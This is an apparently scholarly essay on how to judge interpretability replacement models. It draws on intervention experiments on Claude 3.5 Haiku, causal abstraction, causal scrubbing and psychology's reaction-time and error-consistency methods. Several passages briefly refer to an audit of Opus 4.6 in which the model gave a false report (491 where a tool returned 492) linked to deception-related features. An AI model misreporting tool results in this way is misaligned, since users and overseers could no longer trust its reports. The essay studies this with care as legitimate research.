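In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes, as did the one for Gemma-2-2B on a similar prompt. In the longer route, features for Texas and "capital" combined to promote "Austin".

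The researchers then inhibited groups of features in Haiku by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those that promote "Austin", but barely affected the features that promote capitals in general. The model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

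In the best-known part of the experiment, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the Texas features had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

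This is good evidence that something like a representation of the state helps determine Haiku's answer. If the answer came only from a memorised link to Dallas, changing the state should have made no difference, since the prompt still said Dallas. The result could also have contradicted the graph, because the answer came from Haiku itself. As Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a replacement that misrepresents the target would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But they add that the test still depends on the replacement, because the Texas and California features belong to the transcoder.

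The experiment therefore tests whether the transcoder's Texas and California directions have the predicted effect on Haiku's output, not whether Haiku itself has a separate unit for each state. The answer "Sacramento" alone also doesn't show that the effect passed through every later step in the graph, since part of the California features' output might promote "Sacramento" directly.

Intervening only on the replacement's own features can also miss a false mechanism. In the XOR network, switching off a lookup feature also removes $e$ and $h$ from the target, so both models' outputs change to false and the test doesn't detect the difference. Only a change that the lookup table has no feature for, such as setting $e$ alone to zero, reveals it. Researchers therefore also need to test changes that don't correspond to any of the replacement's features.

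### How closely the effects agree

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions, using the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and calculated the KL divergence between the target network's predictions before and after each removal. A feature's total influence in the graph, over paths of every length, predicted the size of this divergence better than its direct connection to the output or its activation did.

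They then checked how features affect each other. For each pair, they compared the influence shown in the graph with how much the later feature's activation changed when they removed the earlier one. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, was 0.72. This is strong evidence, but the test was lenient. The influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used absolute values and would count it as a success if a feature became stronger when it should have become weaker. Each intervention also covered three layers, so some of the agreement must come from direct effects that the method guarantees.

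A stricter test compares the whole response of the two models. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in the target network and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. Besides changing features, they added directions that features detect and random directions, so this test didn't depend entirely on the replacement's features. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations from an unaltered run to get the change in the target, $\Delta_T$, and in the replacement, $\Delta_R$. They compared these changes by cosine similarity and normalised mean squared error, which in their usual forms are

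$$\cos(\Delta_T,\Delta_R)=\frac{\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_R}{\lVert\Delta_T\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_R\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{NMSE}=\frac{\lVert\Delta_R-\Delta_T\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta_T\rVert^2}$$

The cosine depends only on direction, while the error also depends on size. If the replacement predicts a change in the right direction but three times the correct size, the cosine is 1 and the error is 4.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine of 0.8 would have an error of exactly 0.4, so this is consistent with the replacement getting the size of the change roughly right at first. Some of the agreement may be automatic, because the residual stream carries the original change forward in both models. For some kinds of change and some layers, the cosine was closer to 0.6.

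Agreement then fell with every further layer. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, but the errors in its size grew so large that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. They suspect that frozen normalisation partly causes this. If a change makes the residual stream larger, the target network's normalisation scales it back down, but the local replacement model keeps using the scaling factor from the unaltered run.

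Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors, but they predicted direction slightly less accurately and their errors in size grew faster. Separate transcoders for each layer had similar cosines to cross-layer ones and a lower error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest versions their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. These results don't clearly favour either design, but they suggest that researchers can trust a single link in a graph more than a chain that runs through most of the network, such as the path from the question to the false report in the Opus 4.6 audit.

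These measurements look worse than the Dallas experiment partly because that experiment required less precision. In case studies, researchers usually change a group of features together, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and check only whether other groups become stronger or weaker. A result can pass this check and still be numerically wrong. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, inhibiting features for the final 6 changes its answer from 95 to 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, inhibiting features for the final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, as if they were 6 and 6, but the model answers 91.

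### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction defines exactly what it means for interventions to have the same effects in a simple model and a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both models as sets of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from other variables. The detailed, low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ is usually a neural network, with a variable for every neuron. The simple, high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is the proposed explanation.

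An alignment connects the two. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons and says which activations of that group count as which value. It can leave some neurons out. Together, these assignments give a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the explanation, and a second map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the explanation. The explanation is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention $\mathbf{i}$ that $\omega$ covers,

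$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{i}})\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(\mathbf{i})}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all variables once the model has run. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the explanation. Both orders must lead to the same state.

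The main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm sets $Y_1$ to true if the first pair matches, sets $Y_2$ the same way for the second pair, and then checks whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal. To test whether a network works like this, we have to change whatever corresponds to $Y_1$, but we don't know in advance which activations represent "false".

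Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying activations from another run. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records the activations of the neurons aligned with $Y_1$, and puts those values into a run on a base input. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm outputs false. In the source input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. Copying $Y_1$ from the source makes both $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ false, so the algorithm outputs true. If the network works the same way, its output should also change to true, even though the correct output for each input on its own is false.

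With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 swaps for either variable alone and 531,441 for both together. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and used code to confirm that it passes every test. A single failure would have ruled out an exact match under that alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of such a failure, in which a swap has different effects in the algorithm and the network.

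Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which both models give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to measure faithfulness. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score only measures how often the two models' ordinary outputs agree.

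A small network from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* shows how much the score adds. The network computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, where each input is 0 or 1, from two hidden values:

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2, \qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

It answers true if $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1. Only the input (1, 1) gets there, with a sum of 1.05, so the network is right on all four inputs. The proposed explanation is that $h_1$ stores $x_1$, $h_2$ stores $x_2$, and the network combines them. There are 16 ways to copy $h_1$ from a source into a base. In four of them the algorithm answers true:

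| Base | Source | $h_1$ from source | $h_2$ from base | Sum | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | False |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | False |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | False |

The network is wrong in three of these cases and right in the other twelve, where the answer should be false. Copying $h_2$ instead also gives three failures, so the score is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. The failures occur because each hidden value also contains a little of the other input, and the network needs it to get past the threshold. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on the result of one failed swap. This changed the weights slightly, left the network's answers to ordinary inputs the same and raised the score to 100%.

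A network that always answered false would get 24 of the 32 swaps right, or 75%, so a score of 81.25% is only slightly better. This network passes only two of the eight swaps that should give true. A judge should therefore compare the score with a trivial model's, or report separate scores for swaps that should give true and swaps that should give false. All six failures involve combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that no input can produce. They disprove the claim that each hidden value stores one input, but they are not evidence that the network answers ordinary inputs wrongly.

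Causal abstraction is harder to apply to a transcoder because the transcoder's features overlap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues require interventions on different variables to give the same result in either order. For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in a layer whose state is (1, 1). Setting the component along the first direction to 0 and then the component along the second to 1 gives (0.12, 1.16). The reverse order gives (0, 0.68). A change of coordinates can separate two features in two dimensions, but a transcoder usually has many more features than its layer has dimensions, so no change of coordinates can make all of them independent.

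Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons. This matters for networks like one trained on the shapes task, where the algorithm was not apparent from the weights. Researchers could still learn a rotation of the activations after which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network. The strength of that result depends on how tightly the mapping is restricted, because a flexible enough mapping can make almost anything match.

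### Causal scrubbing and the four axioms

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced an earlier test called causal scrubbing in 2022. It treats an explanation as a claim about which changes to activations shouldn't affect the network's behaviour. If researchers explain a neuron as only registering whether a bracket is open, then replacing its activation with one from any other text where a bracket is open should leave the behaviour unchanged. They make all such replacements at random and measure how much performance the network keeps.

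Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial examples whose mechanisms they knew. Correct explanations passed, and the method could measure how wrong others were, but some false explanations also passed. One reason is that replacing activations can improve the output on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. The result also depends on how detailed the explanation is. For example, according to a comment on the paper, causal scrubbing can distinguish two sorting algorithms, quicksort and merge sort, only if the explanation divides the algorithm into separate steps.

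Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that comparing outputs after an intervention leaves out a direct comparison of the intermediate states. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. For each step they need a function $\alpha$, which translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and a function $\gamma$, which translates back. An explanation then has to meet four axioms, each with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on ordinary inputs:

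| | Testing one step at a time | Testing all steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the intermediate state | Axiom 2 | Axiom 1 |
| Put the explanation's result into the network and compare the final output | Axiom 4 | Axiom 3 |

The tests in the right-hand column matter because small errors can build up from step to step, as they do from layer to layer in a complete replacement model.

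They applied the axioms to a well-known case, a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Given 100 and 50, it should answer 37. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had proposed that the network works in three steps. It represents both numbers as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these into the sine and cosine of the sum at each frequency, and then finds the answer that best fits all five frequencies. Their evidence resembled Axioms 2 and 4, but they hadn't tested whether errors build up.

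The explanation passed with an $\epsilon$ of 0.000335. There were no mismatches, and $\epsilon$ is above zero only because it is the upper limit of a confidence interval. But the second step produces continuous numbers, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two states count as equal. They treated states as equal if they had identical effects on everything that came later. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, Axioms 1 and 2 failed for this step with an $\epsilon$ of 1, the worst possible value.

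The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because all ten of the step's outputs, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, have to match. If each had an even chance of rounding to the same value, all ten would match only about once in a thousand cases. But the successful test is also less impressive, because comparing states adds little to comparing outputs if states count as equal whenever their later effects are equal. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conclude that the explanation doesn't fully capture what the network does.

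A coarse comparison can be right when the details it ignores make no difference. For example, one network was trained to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be true. Its state after the first block matched the explanation perfectly if "A or B" counted as the same clause as "B or A", but $\epsilon$ was 0.849 if the order had to match. The order hardly affected the second block, so ignoring it was reasonable.

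The same network shows why intermediate states need their own test. Palumbo and colleagues had two explanations of its second block, one simple and one more complicated:

| | Error in the intermediate state | Error in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 0.309 | 0.003 |
| Complicated explanation | 0.182 | 0.013 |

The simple explanation predicted the output better but the intermediate state worse, so someone who looked only at outputs would have chosen the explanation that was further from what the neurons did.

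The axioms can't replace interchange interventions, though. If a replacement reproduces every activation on ordinary inputs, putting its results into the network changes nothing, so it passes Axioms 3 and 4. The lookup table for the XOR network would pass all four axioms if $\alpha$ could read the original inputs from the residual stream, but copying a different value of $e$ into the network would show that the table works differently.

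### What can spoil the test

An edit may be so large that it puts the network in a state it would never normally reach. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, although activations are never negative in normal use. They also activated new features far more strongly than usual. In the acronym example, multiplying one feature's activation by −1 had only a minor effect on the output, and they needed −5 to see a clear effect. They suspect that each feature captures only part of the mechanism, so a normal-sized edit leaves much of it working. This explanation is plausible, but a large enough edit can change the output of almost any network, even if the graph is wrong.

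Palumbo and colleagues had the same problem with the network for logical formulas. They counted any activation above 0.5 as active, but they had to set a neuron to 2 to represent it as active. Without this amplification, the error in the final output rose from 0.3% to 13.5% for the simple explanation and from 1.3% to 24.9% for the complicated one. The low output errors in the table therefore depend on exaggerating the neurons' normal activations.

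A control can show that an edit's effect isn't due only to its size. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. The researchers suppressed these features and a group for "habit", and added a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. The edit changed the probability of the last word only when they made it at the line break, where the planning took place according to the graph. If the edit had worked by disrupting the network in general, it should have had some effect at other positions too.

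Backup pathways cause the opposite error, because they can hide the effect of a feature that the network uses. If either of two routes is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that it plays no part. Both the Dallas prompt and "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two routes. In the Jordan prompt, inhibiting either the "sport" features or the Jordan features strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group of features. Parts of the network that were inactive at first may also become active and compensate for an edit.

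In the Opus 4.6 audit, an obvious test would be to inhibit the deception-related features before the model answers. If the model still reported 491, this would fit Anthropic's conclusion, but the precomputed answer might have been enough to produce 491 without those features. It would be more informative to inhibit the precomputed answer too, first alone and then together with the deception-related features. If Anthropic is right, inhibiting the precomputed answer alone should make the model report the tool's 492.

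Freezing attention left a gap in the graph for "Aunt Sally", and it can also hide effects from the intervention test. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Other experiments showed that three features marking correct answers play a crucial role, probably by directing attention. If researchers inhibited one of these features with attention frozen, they could see little change and wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. Repeating the experiment with attention unfrozen would avoid this mistake, but it would no longer test only the connections in the graph.

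Finally, the prompts in published case studies are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that the published examples are a biased selection of successes. They did label and group the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. The Dallas experiment therefore shows that the method can identify a real intermediate step, but not how often it does.

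*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, examined behaviour that had not been chosen to suit a method. AI agents found unexpected behaviour in language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. Other agents then had to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the conversation. This shows that an account of a model's internal activity can seem informative without helping to predict what the model will do. It doesn't show that attribution graphs predict interventions badly, because the experiments changed the prompts and not the internal states.

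## Comparing difficulty, errors and depth of processing

Psychologists can rarely set one of a person's mental states to a chosen value, so they can't run most of the interventions that work on neural networks. Instead, they look for process signatures, which are measurable by-products of how a system computes, such as the time people take, the problems they find hard and the mistakes they make. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls them second-order effects, Newell and Simon's term, because people don't produce them on purpose.

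Signatures can distinguish procedures with the same outputs because they often need different amounts of work on the same problem. Selection sort makes the same number of comparisons on every list of a given length, while insertion sort makes far fewer if the list is already in order. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could therefore tell the two programs apart by timing whether each sorts an ordered list faster than a shuffled one of the same length.

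Only some by-products are evidence about the algorithm. Pylyshyn gives the example of a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast. These timings are evidence about its methods. If it is especially fast at the logarithm of 1, it may have that answer stored. Its rounding errors are evidence about its architecture, because they depend on the size of its storage registers. But if its printing is faint, the cause is mechanical and unrelated to how it calculates.

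In 2022, Alex Taylor and colleagues recommended the same approach, which they call signature testing, for comparing people, animals and machines. Researchers look for characteristic errors, biases and limits, as well as checking whether an animal or a program solves the problem.

### Searching a list in memory

The classic example is an experiment on how people check whether an item belongs to a short list they have just memorised. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed subjects one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After two seconds and a warning signal, a test digit appeared, which was from the list half the time. The subject pulled one lever if the digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't, then tried to recall the whole list in order.

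Each of the eight subjects did 24 practice trials and 144 test trials, with feedback and payoffs that encouraged fast but accurate responses. They pulled the wrong lever only 1.3% of the time, so Sternberg could assume that they usually remembered the list correctly and that differences in reaction time came from how they searched it.

If all the remembered digits were available at once, the length of the list shouldn't affect the time. If people compare the test digit with one remembered digit after another, longer lists should take longer, and the pattern depends on when the search ends. A self-terminating search stops as soon as it finds a match. An exhaustive search always continues to the end of the list. The table gives the average number of comparisons for each:

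| Digits in the list | Self-terminating, digit in list | Self-terminating, digit not in list | Exhaustive, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 |

For a list of $s$ digits, a self-terminating search needs $(s+1)/2$ comparisons on average when the target digit is in the list and $s$ when it isn't. Each extra digit should therefore add half as much time to "yes" responses as to "no" responses. In an exhaustive search, each extra digit should add the same time to both.

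Reaction time rose in almost a straight line, by 37.9 milliseconds per digit, from a starting value of 397 milliseconds. A self-terminating search with that average slope would have given slopes of about 25 milliseconds for "yes" and 51 for "no". The measured slopes differed by only 9.6 milliseconds, mostly because "yes" responses were unusually fast when the list had a single digit. For lists of two to six digits, the difference was 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2, so Sternberg concluded that the search was exhaustive.

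A second experiment supported this. Six subjects each learned a fixed set of one, two or four digits and used it for 60 practice trials and 120 test trials before moving on to another set. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, and the slopes for "yes" and "no" differed by 1.6 milliseconds, which was not significant. Long practice with the same set had evidently not made the search faster.

Asking the subjects to think aloud would probably have given the wrong answer. They reported silently repeating the digits, but their measured search rate was 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can silently pronounce them. Sternberg suggested that the repetition was a separate process for keeping the digits in memory.

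Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive search can be faster than a self-terminating one, which stops when it finds a match. Suppose each comparison takes 38 milliseconds, and finding out whether there was a match takes another 100, during which the search has to pause. An exhaustive search of six digits checks for a match once, at the end, and takes $6\times38+100=328$ milliseconds. A self-terminating search has to check after every comparison, so it takes an average of $3.5\times138=483$ milliseconds even when the digit is in the list. Which search is faster therefore depends on how long each operation takes as well as on the number of steps.

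The experiment gives stronger evidence against some procedures than for any particular one. It counts strongly against a simple self-terminating search. Sternberg also showed that the times rose too steeply for one kind of parallel search, though other parallel models can mimic serial ones. More than 40 years later, *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) reported that researchers still hadn't agreed on what process people use in the task.

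### Separating the stages

The idea of timing mental steps is much older. In the 19th century, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders measured how quickly people pressed a key when they felt a mild shock to the foot. He then shocked either foot and asked them to press a different key for each. The second task took longer, and Donders treated the difference as the time needed to decide which foot had been shocked. His subtraction assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one has finished, and that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged. By the end of the century, some researchers doubted both assumptions, and the method fell out of favour.

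*The discovery of processing stages* (1969), also by Sternberg, introduced the additive-factors method, which doesn't require adding or removing a stage. Researchers make a task harder in two ways, separately and together, and measure the delays. If each change slows a different stage, the delay from both together should equal the sum of the two separate delays. If both slow the same stage, the effect of one will usually depend on the other.

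In the memory experiment, for example, people who see a blurred test digit might first turn it into a clean mental version and then compare that version with the list. If blurring makes this first stage 60 milliseconds longer, the total delay will be 60 milliseconds whether the list has one digit or six. But if people compare the blurred image itself with each remembered digit, and each comparison takes 10 milliseconds longer, the delay will be 10 milliseconds for one digit and 60 for six. Sternberg ran an experiment of this kind in 1967, using test characters partly hidden by a pattern, and concluded that people first encode the character in an abstract form and then compare it with what they remember.

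Additive delays do not prove that there are separate stages. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word appears in while ignoring the word, which may name another colour. In 2011, Stafford and Gurney found that a paler colour and a conflicting word each slowed people down, and that the two delays added together when both were present. They argued that a model with only one process could produce the same pattern, so the additive-factors method was untenable.

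Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that their model's effects were not additive. If they had been, a conflicting word would have caused the same delay at every strength of colour, but in the simulation the delay varied between 1.00 and 1.77 units. Sternberg agreed that models without successive stages can also produce additive delays, but noted that all such models so far had distinct processes, each affected by only one of the changes. Additive delays are therefore better evidence that two processes are separate than that one follows the other.

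### What errors and instructions add

Reaction time is evidence about how much work a system does. The errors it makes can also be evidence about what kind of information it works on. In a 1964 study, R. Conrad found that people recalling a list of letters tended to confuse letters whose names sound alike. This indicated that short-term memory stores letters by sound, since people should confuse letters that look alike if it stored them by shape. Alan Baddeley later found that people also confused similar-sounding words, even when they had only read them.

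The direction of a confusion can also matter. Dawson and Harshman found that people were more likely to mistake an E for an F or an L than the other way round. This fits a process that builds up a letter from its parts. Someone who misses the lowest line of an E is left with an F, but missing a line in an F can't produce an E. If people judged only how similar the two shapes were, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to go mostly one way.

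A regular pattern may still come from how people understand the task rather than from the architecture of the mind. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it and focus on one place. He then named another place, and they pressed a button when they could "see" it. The farther apart the two places were on the map, the longer they took. Kosslyn concluded that mental images themselves have spatial extent.

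Pylyshyn suspected that people took longer over greater distances because they thought the experimenter wanted them to imagine travelling across the map. He and his colleagues showed people a real map with lights that could be switched on at each place, then asked them to picture the map and press a button when they could see the next light in their minds. Distance no longer affected how long they took. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* reports that Liam Bannon got the same result by asking people only for the compass direction from one place to the other. The original pattern was therefore cognitively penetrable and not a fixed property of the architecture.

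### Buller's objection

Researchers who infer the number of steps from reaction time assume that more steps take more time. Buller argues that this requires a stable link between the steps of the computation and the physical processes that carry them out. Suppose one theory implies that problem A needs more steps than problem B, and a rival theory implies the opposite. If people take longer to solve A, that seems to support the first theory, but supporters of the rival can reply that the brain solves B with more steps on faster neurons. Buller cites firing times between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of neuron. If each firing were a step, B could take 20 steps on the fastest neurons and finish in 4 milliseconds, while A could take 10 steps on the slowest and finish in 5.

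If thousands of measurements show that A takes longer, it is very unlikely that B happened to run on faster neurons every time, as the rival's explanation requires. Buller agrees, but argues that this is unlikely only because we expect regular results to have a cause. If the same kind of step could run on any kind of neural process, we would have no reason to expect regular times in the first place. Researchers who use reaction times are therefore committed to the view that each type of computational step corresponds to some type of brain process.

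Even that is enough only if the harder problem requires all the steps of the easier one and some more. If the two problems use different steps, the researchers also need to know how long each kind of step takes. Sternberg's design mostly avoids this issue because a longer list seems to require more comparisons of the same kind, whereas a comparison of addition with chess would involve different kinds of steps.

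Buller's objection is much weaker when researchers can inspect the hardware. In a target network, they can count every multiplication instead of inferring the number of operations from processing time. They can also rule out that some prompts run on faster neurons.

But counting multiplications doesn't solve the whole problem, because the steps of an explanation are larger than multiplications. Several layers may contribute to one step, as with the chain of Copenhagen features that later layers seemed to repeat and strengthen. One layer may also contribute to several steps. So a network that takes 12 layers to produce an answer may not have gone through 12 steps, and a replacement with 12 active features in a row may not have the right number of steps. A judge still needs to link the steps of the explanation to the activations of the target network, and interventions are the best way to test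 that link.

Buller also rejects error rates as evidence, for a different reason. If two theories give the same outputs for the same inputs, they also make the same mistakes, so we can't use mistakes to choose between them. When he presented this argument to psychologists, one of them, Myra Smith, pointed out that real theories never agree so completely. Buller conceded this but said he was concerned with the logic of the problem. For replacement models, Smith's point matters more in practice. The complete replacement for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model chose a different token from the original on half of the test prompts, which leaves many errors to compare.

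### What could take the place of reaction time

A transformer uses the same amount of computation for every token, apart from attention, which needs more as the text gets longer. It takes no longer to predict the token after "2 + 2 =" than the token after a much harder sum of the same length. Reaction time therefore has no direct counterpart within a single prediction. A model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens for harder problems, but the length of the text is part of the output, so any replacement that predicts the same tokens will also match the length.

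The substitutes assessed here are proposals, based on methods that psychologists developed for other purposes. They all require the complete replacement model, because a local replacement model contains error nodes that would make it pass every test.

**Accuracy and problem size.** Psychologists use accuracy to measure difficulty. In a 2022 study, Dawson trained perceptrons, very simple neural networks, to estimate the chance of a reward from combinations of cues. They did especially badly when the cues followed an XOR rule and the chance was low. People who learned a similar task were also less accurate in the conditions that were hard for the networks, and Dawson proposed the perceptron as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. The agreement is rather weak evidence, because the design had only four conditions (two rules and two levels of probability), and two random rankings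 of four conditions have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing completely. XOR may also be hard for many kinds of learner.

Someone judging a replacement model can test it and its target on hundreds of conditions, chosen so that rival mechanisms would do badly on different ones. Suppose the target network adds long numbers digit by digit and gets each digit right 98% of the time. It should be right on $0.98^2\approx96\%$ of two-digit sums and $0.98^{10}\approx82\%$ of ten-digit sums. A lookup table's accuracy would instead depend on how often each sum appeared in training. Since short sums are also more common, the test would need to include some long but common sums and some short but rare ones. If the target fails on the long sums and the replacement fails on the rare ones, they probably use different methods, even if their average accuracy is the same.

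The additive-factors method also has a counterpart, though the arithmetic is different. The times of successive stages add up, but if two independent steps both have to succeed, their success rates multiply. Take prompts like "the capital of the state containing Dallas". An obscure city should make it harder to identify the state, and an obscure capital should make it harder to get from the state to the capital. With invented success rates, a network that relies on both steps would give the right answer this often:

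| | Well-known capital | Obscure capital |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known city | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67 |
| Obscure city | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 |

An obscure city lowers accuracy by 16% in both columns. If the network had memorised direct links between cities and capitals, accuracy would depend on how often each pair occurred together, and we would have no reason to expect the same percentage drop in both columns. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use both routes, so its results might not fit either pattern neatly. A replacement passes the test if its four numbers change in the same way as the target's. A match would support two separate processes but wouldn't prove their order, as with additive delays in people.

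**The layer at which an answer becomes readable.** Psychologists sometimes use brain waves to time a single stage of mental processing. A pattern called the P300, which appears about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, may indicate how long people take to recognise it, even if they respond much later. In a transformer, researchers can take the residual stream after each layer, apply the network's final conversion into token scores, and note the layer at which the eventual answer first has the highest score. They can also train a probe at each layer to predict the answer. If the answer becomes readable earlier for some prompts than for others in the target network, the prompts should fall in much the same order in a faithful replacement.

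The network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) shows how misleading this measure can be. The network first computes the answer in its second layer, at neuron $i$, but a probe could find it one layer earlier by doing the last step itself. The sum $e+f+g+h$ is 2 when both pairs differ and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe that checks whether the sum is above 1.5 is right on all 16 inputs.

The lookup table for this network would pass both versions of the test. Its first-layer features already determine the answer, but they write it to the second layer's output, where the target also writes it. The residual stream is therefore the same in both models after each layer, and the answer becomes readable at the same depth. So agreement in depth is only weak evidence that a cross-layer transcoder has the right steps. Disagreement would be more informative: if the target settled on "Austin" in a late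 layer and the complete replacement did so in the first few, the replacement would probably be using a shortcut.

### Shared errors

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on completely different problems. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a score that measures whether two systems fail on the same ones. They first calculate how often the systems would agree by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

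$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The error-consistency score compares this with the agreement they actually observe, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

A score of 1 means the systems fail on exactly the same problems, 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict, and a negative score means they agree less often than that.

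Suppose a target network and its replacement each solve 80 of 100 problems. By chance they would agree on $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of them. The judge finds that they agree on 92%:

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Only the target right | 16 | 4 |
| Only the replacement right | 16 | 4 |

The score is $(0.92-0.68)/0.32=0.75$, so the replacement achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. The raw figure of 92% is higher because it includes the 68% of problems that would have matched by chance.

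With only 100 problems, the score is also quite uncertain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers have not always reported this uncertainty and recommends bootstrapping. The judge draws 100 problems at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. Doing this many times shows how much the score varies. In this example, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9. With 1,000 problems and the same percentages, it would narrow to about 0.7 to 0.8.

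A replacement that is right where the target is wrong counts as a failure, because it is supposed to explain the target, including its mistakes. Suppose the replacement solves 95% of the problems and the target still solves 80%. They must then disagree on at least 15%, so they can agree on at most 85%. Chance agreement is now 77%, and the best possible score is $(0.85-0.77)/0.23=0.35$. If the replacement solved every problem, it would explain none of the target's errors, and its score would be exactly 0.

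If a test includes only prompts that the target gets right, the score is 0 however good the replacement is, because the target makes no errors for the replacement to share. The 50% agreement for the 18-layer model came from prompts of this kind, so it isn't evidence about shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues advise using tasks on which both systems do better than chance but make some errors.

They used the score to compare people with 16 standard image-recognition networks. The images included line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with each other well beyond chance about which images were hard. The networks agreed with each other even more, although they were less accurate than people (54% compared with 75% on silhouettes). But consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and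 on images with conflicting textures. This was also true of CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that some researchers had called the best current model of the primate visual system. It behaved much like an ordinary network without feedback.

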